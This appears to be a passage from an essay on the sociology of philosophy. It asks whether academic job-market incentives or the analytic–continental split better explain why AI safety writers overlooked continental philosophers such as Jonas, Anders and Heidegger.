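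The papers in the Karlsruhe review are better evidence of movement. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two analytic philosophers who had written mainly about other subjects, argued that AI agents built on language models could make a catastrophe less likely. Leonard Dung, a German analytic philosopher, has three papers in the review, from 2023 and 2024, on AI suffering, misalignment and human disempowerment. Arvan, who had counted the jobs, also has a paper in it, on controlling artificial moral agents.

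The timing fits the career explanation, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and made AI more important to everyone just as AI jobs were becoming a larger share of the market. Comparing philosophers with and without permanent posts would help to separate the two causes, because both groups saw ChatGPT arrive but only those without permanent posts still needed one. If junior philosophers turned to AI much faster than senior colleagues in the same speciality, career incentives would probably be part of the reason, although younger people may also find it easier to change subject.

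Some philosophers openly treat AI as a way to get hired. An American adjunct, commenting on the Daily Nous version of Lassiter's study, *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and return to their own interests once they had a post. A philosopher who followed this advice would probably choose AI ethics, since so few departments ask for AI safety. Her publications would make philosophers look more interested in AI but would do little to connect them with people who worry about AI catastrophe.

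Philosophers may also have missed some jobs outside universities. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA research organizations should post jobs on philjobs.org*, argued that the movement's research organisations could attract talented people by advertising on the job site that philosophers already use. An organisation that advertised only within the movement would have hired people who already had ties to it, so access to these careers would have depended partly on personal networks.

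Company jobs for philosophers are still few compared with university posts, and they have not protected philosophy at universities. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time* criticises the University of Dundee, where Askell studied philosophy, for proposing to stop offering the subject as a named degree.

The career explanation does not account for the neglect of Jonas and Anders, the best-known of the overlooked authors. Jonas wrote about runaway technology without any encouragement from an AI job market, and Anders did so without ever holding a university chair, yet AI safety writers still left out their relevant work.

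### Whether jobs follow the split or created it

Defenders of the split explanation can argue that the job market divides along the analytic–continental line. Departments advertise continental philosophy as a separate speciality, and they fill AI posts mostly with ethicists and philosophers of mind. If a student's tradition determines which jobs she can get, and her job determines whether she meets computer scientists, then the split is still the underlying cause of the isolation and acts through careers.

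But the job market also helped to create the split. *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* describes how American deans and heads of department initially tried to build balanced departments after the war. Elite universities were competing for staff, graduates trained in modern logic were scarce, and higher education was growing very fast. Within a decade, these conditions strongly favoured departments that had invested in analytic philosophy. By the late 1960s, analytic philosophy was so dominant in America that people began to contrast it with "continental" philosophy, whereas they had previously contrasted scientific with humanistic approaches. This adds detail to the sociological account of the split and reverses its order of causes, because the hiring pattern came before the division. AI safety writers later learned their philosophy from the analytic side, which by then held most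 of the posts.

On this account, what American students read didn't depend only on which arguments were better. If universities had expanded more slowly, or if logicians had been easier to find, more of the philosophers who later wrote about AI might have studied phenomenology. The split would still explain why AI safety writers overlooked Heidegger, but only as a means by which the post-war job market affected what they read.

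The lack of rewards for work on AI risk affected philosophers on both sides, so this part of the career explanation is a rival to the split. In 2010 a German logician and a German phenomenologist faced the same habilitation requirement and contract limits, and neither could expect a chair for writing about superintelligence. This explanation is strongest for the years in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote the field's standard works, when only about one in a hundred philosophy job advertisements mentioned AI. The recent preference for hiring ethicists and philosophers of mind could mediate the split's effect, but it came too late to have shaped those works.
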